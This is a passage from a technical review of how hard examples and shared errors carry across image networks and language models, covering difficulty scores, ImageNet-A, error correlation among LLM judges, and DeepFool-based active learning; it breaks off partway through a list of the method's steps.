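where p lists the network's probability for every class, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives "cat" 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "frog" 0.1. If the image shows a cat, the early error is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the early error is √(0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1²), or about 1.07. A related score, GraNd, is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's weights, which measures how strongly training on that one image would change the network. Attackers use the gradient with respect to the pixels instead.

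Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth, which measures how many layers a trained network needs before its answer settles:

1. Run the training images through the network and store what each layer outputs.
2. At each layer, find the 30 training images whose outputs are most similar to those of the image being scored. The most common label among them is that layer's answer.
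3. Find the earliest layer from which every answer matches the network's final prediction. The number of that layer is the prediction depth.

If the final prediction is "bird" and the answers from layer 0 (the raw image) to layer 5 are plane, bird, plane, bird, bird and bird, the prediction depth is 3.

Most of these scores require the correct label, so they can't rank unlabelled images. Prediction depth can, because it compares each layer with the network's own prediction, but it still needs labels for the training images.

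### How much the scores vary between runs

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured how much difficulty scores change between runs of one architecture. They trained 40 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and calculated several difficulty scores for every training image. The scores of harder images generally varied more from run to run.

They then averaged the scores over five runs, ranked the images, and repeated this with another five runs. The median change in rank was 3 to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. The 95% range of these changes reached 10 to 40% of the dataset. When they split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5 to 20% changed halves between the two sets of runs.

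Kwok and colleagues don't say how many runs are enough, and the answer depends on how the scores will be used. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error of a five-run score takes about 20 runs. That many runs is practical for a small network but rarely for a large one, which is a reason to score images with small networks if their scores agree with those of large networks.

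The choice of score seems to matter less than the number of runs. After averaging over runs, Kwok and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.6 between all the scores they compared, and a single common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. Combining the scores into that factor didn't make the ranking more stable. But they scored only images the networks had trained on, and an image can be hard in a different way when a network has never seen its label.

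### A shared order of learning

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested whether networks learn images in the same order. They trained 27 ResNet-50s, 22 AlexNets and 6 DenseNets on ImageNet. For each image and epoch, they calculated the share of networks of one architecture that classified the image correctly:

share correct = (networks that classify the image correctly) / (all networks of that architecture)

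Throughout training, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong on most images. As training went on, images moved from the second group to the first. If the networks had learned independently and were 50% accurate, about half of them would have gotten any given image right.

Averaging the share over all epochs gives a score that is high for images that networks learn early. The scores from two groups of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with an error rate of 45%, compared with 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, and then learned others.

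These correlations are between averages over many networks. Averaging removes most of the noise that Kwok and colleagues measured, so two individual networks would agree less. All three architectures are also convolutional.

Hacohen and colleagues divided a training set into parts, trained a separate group of networks on each, and found that the groups learned to classify the test images in almost the same order. In contrast, Szegedy and colleagues found that the smallest adversarial perturbations rarely transferred between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. An image's natural difficulty may therefore depend less on the training data than the effect of these perturbations does.

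A shared learning order could come from the images or from the way networks learn. Hacohen and colleagues varied the data and the architecture in turn. They first kept the architecture, a small version of VGG, and changed the data. On photographs of small mammals, the networks learned in a common order. When the researchers shuffled these photographs' labels, each network still memorised the whole training set, but in a different order. The common order also largely disappeared on artificial images of striped patches, in 12 overlapping classes that differed in angle and colour. In a third test, fully connected networks learned to separate points drawn from two heavily overlapping clouds, and their orders looked independent.

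They then replaced the neural networks with AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple classifiers one at a time, and kept the data the same. On CIFAR-10, the order in which AdaBoost learned images had a correlation of only 0.35 with the neural networks' order, and 0.05 when AdaBoost used features from a trained network instead of raw pixels.

So neither the data nor the use of neural networks is enough on its own to produce the common order. The order probably arises because many natural images of a class share patterns, which networks tend to find in a similar sequence. When the labels are shuffled, images with the same label no longer share such patterns. The AdaBoost comparison is weaker evidence than the shuffled-label one, because AdaBoost gives extra weight at each step to the examples it has got wrong so far, which could change the order by itself. AdaBoost was also much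 less accurate than the networks.

### Where architectures disagree

Networks can disagree about how hard particular images are even when the overall correlation is high. Kwok and colleagues compared versions of ResNet and VGG that differed in width and depth, training each at least 20 times. For many images, average difficulty differed between two architectures by more than the variation between runs would explain. These differences were clearer between ResNet and VGG than between a shallow and a deep ResNet.

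Kwok and colleagues used a simple classifier to identify a network's architecture from its scores on eight images. With the eight images whose scores depended most on architecture, the classifier distinguished VGG-16 from ResNet-20 perfectly in runs not used for training, for most types of score. It was less reliable with eight random images, and no better than guessing with the eight images least affected by architecture.

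The eight most sensitive images were visibly harder than the eight least sensitive. This is a problem for using one network to choose images for another, because the choice is made among the harder images. But the test shows only that the differences are consistent. With 20 runs per architecture, a consistent difference can still be too small to change which images a labelling budget would cover.

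Baldock and colleagues compared prediction depths in a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 and a fully connected network, training 250 of each on each of four image datasets. The depths were similar across architectures, but more similar between the two convolutional networks than between VGG-16 and the fully connected network. The fully connected network was much less accurate on CIFAR-10 (59%, compared with 83% for each of the others), so its depths may differ partly because it had learned the task poorly.

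### Images that every network gets right or wrong

The hardest images for one network may be hard for all networks. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, counted such images among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. They first trained variants of a ResNet-18, each differing in one respect, such as the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) or the order of the images. They then repeated the count with 11 published models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, CLIP, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a network that processes only small patches of the image.

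| Networks | All correct | All wrong | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 variants of ResNet-18 | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 11 very different models | 46.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
| 13 independent networks, equally hard images | 0.8% | almost none | 99.2% |

(For the 11 models, Meding and colleagues describe the first two groups in one place as unanimous and in another as unanimous except for one model.)

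The last row shows the result if each network were right on 69% of images, the average accuracy of the ResNet-18 variants, and made its errors independently of the others. All 13 would then be right on about 0.8% of images (0.69¹³) and all wrong on about one in four million.

Error consistency, which measures agreement after correcting for accuracy, was around 0.7 between the original ResNet-18 and each variant. Changing the architecture lowered it no more than tiny random differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic did. On this measure, two convolutional architectures agree about as well as two runs of one architecture. This is compatible with the differences that Kwok and colleagues found, because error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, and small shifts that show up over 20 runs can't be detected in one pair of networks. For images unlike the training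 photographs, Meding and colleagues cite lower values between convolutional networks, from 0.48 to 0.67.

Meding and colleagues then removed the images that all the networks got right or all got wrong, and measured error consistency on the rest. It fell sharply, in many cases to almost zero. They conclude that the removed images had made the networks look more similar than they are.

Part of this fall is due to arithmetic. Suppose two networks each classify 700 of 1,000 images correctly, with 637 that both get right and 237 that both get wrong. Their error consistency is 0.70. If we remove 482 images that every network gets right and 143 that every network gets wrong, the proportions in the first row of the table, the 126 images on which the two networks disagree become a third of the total. Error consistency falls to 0.31, although neither network's answers have changed. The drop itself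 is therefore weak evidence that networks have little in common on the remaining images. Values near zero are lower than in this example, so they do suggest this for some pairs.

The networks agree most about images that are very easy or almost impossible. An active learning method that selects uncertain images for labelling will probably pick many between these extremes, where one network's errors predict another's less well.

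### Photographs selected to fool one network

ImageNet-A is the closest natural equivalent of a transfer experiment, since its photographs were selected because they fooled one architecture and were then used to test others. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) collected photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran ten crops of each photograph through two ResNet-50s and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often any one confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, could appear. Finally, they checked the remaining photographs by hand and kept the clear ones that belonged to a single class.

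Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and the researchers kept 80 of those. The full dataset has 7,500 photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. Ordinary networks usually reach at least 90% accuracy on normal photographs of the same classes.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
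|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 (a ResNet with redesigned blocks) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% |

The ResNet-50 in the table is a new copy that was not used to filter the photographs, so it is a useful baseline. DenseNet-121 did no better than this copy, so the photographs were as hard for a different convolutional architecture as for the one used to select them. Transfer was weaker for the better architectures, though even DeiT-base misclassified more than 70% of the photographs.

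Much newer networks get most of these photographs right. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for several large vision models, each topped with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. The DINOv3 model, which learns from images without labels, reached 86.9% on ImageNet-A and 88.4% on ImageNet's ordinary validation images. PEcore, which learns from images paired with text, reached 89.0% and 89.3%. The comparison between the two image sets is rough because ImageNet-A leaves out easily confused classes.

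Current models also differ a lot on these images. AIMv2, another model in the same comparison, was only half a point less accurate than DINOv3 on ordinary images but scored 74.5% on ImageNet-A. At least 12% of the photographs in ImageNet-A must therefore be ones that DINOv3 classifies correctly and AIMv2 doesn't. These total scores don't show whether other models also misclassify the photographs that DINOv3 gets wrong. They do show that images collected because they were hard for one generation of networks can become easy for later ones, which limits how long a labelled set chosen that way stays useful as a source of hard images.

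Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 labelled hard photographs. Its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. Labelling about 6,000 images that are very hard for a network may therefore do little to improve its accuracy on other hard images. The experiment doesn't show whether labelling randomly chosen photographs would have worked any better, because it had no comparison with 6,000 ordinary photographs.

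### Small networks that find images confusing for large ones

Albiero, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*, tested the confusion score, a measure of difficulty that needs no labels for the images it ranks. They trained three copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starts. At each epoch, they averaged the three copies' probabilities for an image and calculated the entropy of the average. The confusion score is the mean of these entropies over training. It is high when the copies are unsure, disagree, or take a long time to settle.

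They compared the ResNet-50 scores with the errors of 18 published models, including larger ResNets, convolutional networks from the RegNet family and vision transformers. Every model made more errors on images with higher scores. Larger models and models trained on more data made fewer errors at any given score. Confusion scores calculated separately for ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152 ranked images in much the same order. Agreement between ResNet-50 and a large RegNet was slightly weaker.

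This directly supports using a small network to find images that a large one gets wrong. The method can use even less compute, because about 20 epochs of training gave scores similar to those from 100, although three copies of the network gave less noisy results than one. But an error rate that rises with the score shows only that difficulty is broadly similar across the models. Two models could each be wrong on half of the high-scoring images without being wrong on the same half.

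Albiero and colleagues also used the scores to train a ResNet-50 with a method that gives more weight to the group of images with the highest loss. The error rate on the most confusing images fell from 81.9% to 80.6%, but on the others it rose from 25.0% to 25.8%. Since most images have low scores, overall accuracy fell. This suggests that hard images are easier to find than to learn from, though the experiment doesn't measure the value of new labels, because it only reweighted existing ones.

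### Whether hard images are easier to perturb

If naturally hard images lay close to the decision boundary, small perturbations would change a network's answer on them, and research on adversarial examples would apply to hard examples too. Baldock and colleagues tested this by comparing prediction depth with the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, which they call the adversarial input margin. They estimated the margin with a first-order formula. If z_i is the network's score for the class it predicts and z_j its score for another class, then

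margin ≈ the smallest value, over all other classes j, of |z_i − z_j| / ‖gradient of (z_i − z_j)‖

The numerator is the lead that the perturbation has to overcome, and the denominator is how quickly that lead can shrink as the pixels change. For example, if "cat" leads "dog" by 4 with a gradient of size 8, the distance to "dog" is 0.5. If "cat" leads "fox" by 6 with a gradient of size 20, the distance to "fox" is 0.3, which is the margin because it is the smaller of the two.

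In 25 VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's average depth and the logarithm of its average margin was −0.69, so images whose answers settled late were generally easier to perturb. Depth accounts for about half of the variation in the log margin. Margins varied more among images whose answers settled early.

The link is real, but it is weaker evidence of adversarial weakness than it seems. The lead in the numerator also measures the network's confidence, and the smallest lead alone had almost the same correlation with depth, −0.70. The result may therefore mainly show that networks are less confident about images that take more layers to classify. The margin is also a linear estimate, not the result of an actual attack. Baldock and colleagues measured depth and margin on the same networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether an image that is hard for one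 network is easy to perturb on another. Testing that would require ranking images with one architecture and attacking them on a different one.

A low prediction depth also doesn't guarantee a correct classification. Baldock and colleagues found images that a network classifies consistently from its early layers onward, but wrongly, such as birds in flight against a blue sky that look like aeroplanes. These images are hard in the sense that networks misclassify them, but they probably lie far from the decision boundary, so a method that selects easily perturbed images would miss them.

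Hendrycks and colleagues provide some evidence that resistance to small perturbations doesn't help with naturally hard photographs. Adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with perturbations, gave 1.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.2% for ordinary training. Accuracy was so close to zero that it couldn't fall much, but it had plenty of room to improve and didn't.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous pictures

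The same images could also be hard for different networks because the images are mislabeled, or because a picture shows several things, such as a desk, a lamp and a keyboard, and the label names only one.

Wrong labels explain only part of the agreement on ImageNet. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that around 6% of the validation images are mislabelled. Even if all of these were among the 14.3% that every ResNet-18 variant got wrong, more than half of that group would still be correctly labelled. Meding and colleagues also checked the images that a label-checking program had flagged and found that these images made only a minor difference to the count.

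Ambiguity probably explains more of the difficulty. Meding and colleagues asked eight people about a sample of easy, hard and in-between images, and analysed those without known label errors. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on images where people saw a clear main category and 37% where people saw none. Unusual presentation mattered about as much, with 61% accuracy on normal pictures and 34% on very odd ones. But the number of object categories in a picture correlated with accuracy at only −0.37, and no single factor explained most of the difference. People could also tell which of two images would be easier for the networks 81% of the time, so much of what makes an image hard for networks is visible to people.

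ImageNet-A is stronger evidence that some shared hard images have correct, clear labels. Graduate students who had memorised the classes checked every photograph and rejected those that showed more than one class. If people classify about 90% correctly, faulty or ambiguous pictures can't explain a DenseNet's 98% error rate. But the researchers filtered the photographs too heavily for the dataset to show how common such images are in an ordinary unlabelled pool.

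A label is more useful for some kinds of hard image than for others. Baldock and colleagues separated them by measuring prediction depth twice, once when the image and its label were in the training set and once when they were not. Three kinds of difficulty stood out:

- **Looks like another class.** The answer settles early without the label, usually on the wrong class, and late with it. Mislabelled images behave this way, and so do the birds that resemble aeroplanes.
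- **Ambiguous without its label.** The answer settles late without the label but early with it. For a ResNet-18, ostriches were a typical case among pictures of birds.
- **Ambiguous either way.** The answer settles late in both cases. These are often unclear photographs or rare types of bird.

Labels look most worth paying for when images are ambiguous only without them, because a network can easily connect such an image to others of its class once it has the label. Baldock and colleagues didn't test whether labelling these images improves accuracy on other images. Their method also can't find them in an unlabelled pool, because measuring an image's depth when it is in the training set requires its label.

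## Shared errors among language models

Researchers can train many image networks, changing one thing at a time. Large language models cost too much to train for that, so researchers usually give the same questions to models that companies have released and compare their mistakes. Because these models differ in many ways, it is easier to measure how much their errors overlap than to explain why.

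### Agreement between models that are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three sets of answers. The first covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The second covers 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairings by hand.

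When both models in a pair got a leaderboard question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed 12.7% and 33.3% of the time, respectively. On the résumés, the differences between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies.

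Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how agreement depends on the developer, architecture, size and accuracy of the two models. The table shows what their coefficients imply for pairs that are average in other respects.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, both one standard deviation below average accuracy | 39% | 52% |
| Different companies, both of average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
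| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 45% | 74% |
| Same company, both of average accuracy | 46% | 62% |
| Same base architecture, both of average accuracy | 47% | not known |

Accurate models agree more on their errors in both sets, but the effect is much larger on HELM. Many HELM models are proprietary, with undisclosed architectures, so the effect of accuracy may partly reflect similarities that the regression couldn't include. On Hugging Face, models of similar size also agreed more. Sharing a developer made no statistically clear difference on the résumés.

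Some pairs of models almost always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any link between the two models.

### A measure that separates different mistakes

Error consistency doesn't distinguish one wrong answer from another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it to take account of which option each model prefers and how strongly. They call the result CAPA. For questions with m options,

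- observed agreement: c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o
- agreement expected by chance: c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option
- CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two fully confident models answer 1,000 four-option questions. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 200, and each is the only one right on another 100. Their error consistency is 0.52 whichever wrong options they choose. When both are wrong, CAPA depends on how often they choose the same option. It is 0.58 if they always do, and 0.31 if they do a third of the time, as expected from random choice among the wrong options. The second value is still well above zero because the models miss the same questions more often than chance predicts.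 A high CAPA can therefore come from shared difficulty as well as from shared wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This agrees with Kim's result, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

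### Newer models and other tasks

The pattern also appears in more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Among ten judges built from five small open models, the correlation was 0.21. To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues convert n judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

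n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten small judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three large ones about 1.4.

Errors overlapped much less between strong and weak models. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. The maximum possible for such a pair is about 0.5, because the small models made about three times as many errors. On this task, a small model's errors are therefore little help in finding the comparisons a frontier model gets wrong, although its uncertainty might be more informative.

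The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

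A correlation this high is possible without any shared reasoning, because both errors contain the same outcome. Two forecasters could choose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If half the questions resolved as yes, the variance of the outcome would be 0.25 and that of each forecast 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors would be 0.25 / 0.3125, or 0.8. The real models forecast much better than that, so this example can't be used to estimate how much of the 0.77 is an artefact.

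*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers give no chance baseline, but choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. Four of the models did better on their own, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 random guessers, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The 98.4% figure is therefore no evidence that the models collectively know the answers, although Manrique and colleagues interpret it that way.

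Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* derives the lowest error rate that a majority vote can reach on two-option questions, however many models take part. Suppose that each model's answer depends on a hidden score, and that the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ. If every model has accuracy α, the error rate of the vote approaches

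Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives this as a general result. With models that are 80% accurate and a correlation of 0.5, the vote is still wrong about 12% of the time.

### What else could produce the agreement

**Question difficulty.** Models will miss the same questions if some questions are harder than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) made the most direct attempt to account for this. Nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. Kohli grouped the items by how much the people disagreed and simulated models that made independent errors within each group. The simulated models' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, while the real models' was right 72%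 of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall with three groups, and 13.5% with ten.

But an item that is easy for people can still be hard for models. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the errors of the small open models. With this measure, the correlation between frontier models barely changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is a weak test, since the small models' errors poorly predict the large models' errors. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. All three results suggest that difficulty is not the main cause, but none uses a measure of difficulty for the models in question.

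**Tempting options.** A wrong option may attract nearly every model because it contains a common misconception. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate h, the average probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If the pair's error rates are p₁ and p₂, then among cases where at least one of the two is wrong, the expected share in which both give the same wrong answer is

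h · p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

With error rates of 30% and h = 0.6, the expected share is 10.6%. Tieman and Markou report the excess over the expected share as a kappa, where 0 means no excess. The average kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 and was lowest for pairs of models whose free-text answers shared the least sequential structure. Some agreement therefore remains after the correction, but much less than in the raw figures.

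Their formula still treats every question as equally hard. Suppose half the questions are hard, and each model in the example is wrong on 50% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones. If their errors are otherwise independent, the share of matching wrong answers would rise to 16.6%, giving a kappa of 0.07. Differences in difficulty alone could produce much of the remaining excess.

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that the benchmark counts as an error. This could also make agreement rise with accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and every model answers those 50 correctly but picks a wrong option at random whenever it misses one of the others. Two weak models that are both marked wrong on 400 questions will agree on about 167 of them, or 42%. Two strong models that are both marked wrong on only 100 will agree on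 about 67% of them.

Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42 to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate image models were on images flagged as mislabelled. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious questions in seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. But unanimous disagreement with a key doesn't prove that the key is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models that answer questions about images all chose the same option, which differed from the key's, on 117 of 1,500 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, so some of the 117 are probably shared mistakes.

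Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, which raised the correlation among the small judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. Wrong labels could still affect the frontier judges more, because those judges make far fewer errors. If 4% of the labels were wrong, the correlation between judges with a measured error rate of 8% would be about 0.43 even if their real errors were independent.

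**Shared training data and distillation.** Companies train on much of the same public text, and some train models on the outputs of other models, which is called distillation. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer to limit this effect, and Kim and colleagues included the developer and, where known, the base architecture in their regression. Neither method detects a model distilled from another company's model. A few near-copies can distort a comparison. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that overall skill did not explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small model. Ali traced the remaining structure, which was marginal, to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

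Companies rarely publish their training data, so nobody has isolated its effect on shared errors in released models. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight language models further on the same financial sentences and found that errors were correlated more widely among them than among image classifiers trained on the same photographs. They didn't vary the data, and their image classifiers included very different methods, such as random forests, so the comparison can't show how much the shared data contributed.

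| Study | Question difficulty | Tempting options | Wrong keys | Related models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Only counts questions both models miss | No | No | Developer and, on Hugging Face, architecture |
| Goel and colleagues | Separate check | No | No | Leaves out pairs from one developer |
| Tieman and Markou | No | Yes | Partly, since a wrong key looks like a tempting option | No |
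| Kohli | Human disagreement | Partly, through each model's bias towards certain labels | 100 human labels per item | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | Errors of small models | Not relevant with two options | Random flips, small judges only | Compares providers |
| Manrique and colleagues | No | No | Expert review | No |
| Spiro | No | Not relevant | Uses known outcomes | No |

No study controls for all four explanations. They matter differently for labelling, because hard questions, tempting options, shared data and distillation all lead models to share real mistakes, while only wrong answer keys cause models' correct answers to be counted as shared errors.

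### Errors that a committee cannot find

A committee selects the inputs on which its members disagree, so it never selects an input that all of them get wrong in the same way. Suppose two committees, each with three models, classify 1,000 unlabelled inputs. In the first committee, each model makes 100 errors. All three give the same wrong answer on 40 inputs, and each makes its other 60 errors alone. The models in the second committee make fewer errors alone, but they still make the 40 shared errors.

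| | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per model | 100 | 60 |
| Errors that all three make alike | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that one model makes alone | 60 | 20 |
| Inputs with disagreement, sent to people | 180 | 60 |
| Inputs with full agreement, not sent | 820 | 940 |
| Wrong answers among those not sent | 40 | 40 |
| Share of each model's errors that people see | 60% | 33% |

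The second committee needs a third as many labels, but people see a smaller share of each model's errors. If models become more alike as they improve, as Kim and Goel found, disagreement will reveal a smaller share of their mistakes.

Uncertainty scores won't help find the 40 shared errors either if the models are confident in their wrong answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared had high confidence, averaging about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. These averages come from only 12 questions that both got wrong.

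In Kohli's study, all nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them. A committee that sends only disagreements to people would have missed these errors. On another 22 items, all nine models were wrong but did not all give the same label, so the committee would have sent those items to people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the rate of missed errors would probably be lower on ordinary data.

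Language models are less often unanimously wrong on questions with clearer answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. On closer inspection, four of the six counted as real shared errors. Even four may be too many, because in one case the models gave the right quantity per mole while the answer key gave it per gram.

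One remedy is to have people label a random sample of the inputs on which the committee agrees. In the second committee, they would have to label about 24 such inputs for each shared error they found. Another is to add a model that makes different mistakes. Suppose there are only two classes and a weaker model, right 66% of the time, makes errors unrelated to those of the other three. It would disagree with them on about 26 of their 40 shared errors, but also on 306 of the 900 inputs they all get right. People who labeled these disagreements would label about 13 inputs for each shared error found, roughly half as many as with random checks but still far more than the one label needed for each error the original committee exposes.

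## Using distance to an adversarial example to choose what to label

The smaller the perturbation needed to change a network's answer, the closer the image lies to the network's decision boundary. Images near the boundary can be especially useful to label, so an adversarial attack can also be used to choose them. In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) built a labelling method on this idea and tested whether labelled images chosen using one network also help train another.

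### Why the boundary matters

Suppose inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the class changes from "cat" to "dog" at one unknown point. Ten labels at random positions leave a gap about 0.18 wide in which the change could lie. If we instead label the middle of the remaining gap each time, ten labels narrow it to about 0.001. Random labelling would need about 2,000 labels to do as well, because most of them would fall where the class is already known.

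Balcan and colleagues, cited by Ducoffe and Precioso, showed that savings this large are possible in specific cases. They are harder to achieve with real images. Some images lie near the boundary because they are ambiguous, so the network learns little from their labels. Images the network confidently misclassifies, such as birds it takes for aeroplanes, probably lie too far from the boundary to be chosen.

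The distance is also hard to measure. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w · x + b, where the sign of the score gives the class, the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. A deep network's boundary is a complicated surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and no formula gives its nearest point. The distance to the nearest image in the dataset that the network puts in another class is a poor substitute, since that image may lie far beyond the boundary. An adversarial example gives a better estimate. The network puts the original image and the altered version in different classes, so the straight line between them must cross the boundary. The length of that line is therefore an upper limit on the distance, and smaller perturbations give tighter limits.

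### How DeepFool estimates the distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. For a linear classifier, the shortest way to the boundary is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

DeepFool treats a deep network as if it were linear near the current point. It replaces w with the gradient of the score, ∇f, takes the step, and recalculates the gradient at the new point:

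xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The search for an adversarial example stops when the predicted class changes. For example, a classifier with two inputs and the score f = x₁² + x₂² − 1 has a circle of radius 1 as its boundary. The point (2, 0) is exactly 1 away from that boundary.

| Step | Current point | Score | Size of gradient | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
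| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |

The three steps add up to 0.9997. Because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool makes the final perturbation 2% longer.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class and steps towards the nearest. Its estimate is the first-order margin that Baldock and colleagues used (the predicted class's lead divided by the size of that lead's gradient), which it recalculates after every step. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. On a small network that classifies digits, its perturbations averaged 20% of the length of the image (treated as a vector of pixel values), compared with 25% for the search method of Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool took 0.11 seconds to find each perturbation, and the search method took more than 4.

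### DeepFool Active Learning

Ducoffe and Precioso's method repeats five steps:

1. Train the network on the images labelled so far.
2. Draw a random pool of unlabelled images.
3. Run DeepFool on each one and record the length of the perturbation.
4. Have people label the images with the shortest perturbations.
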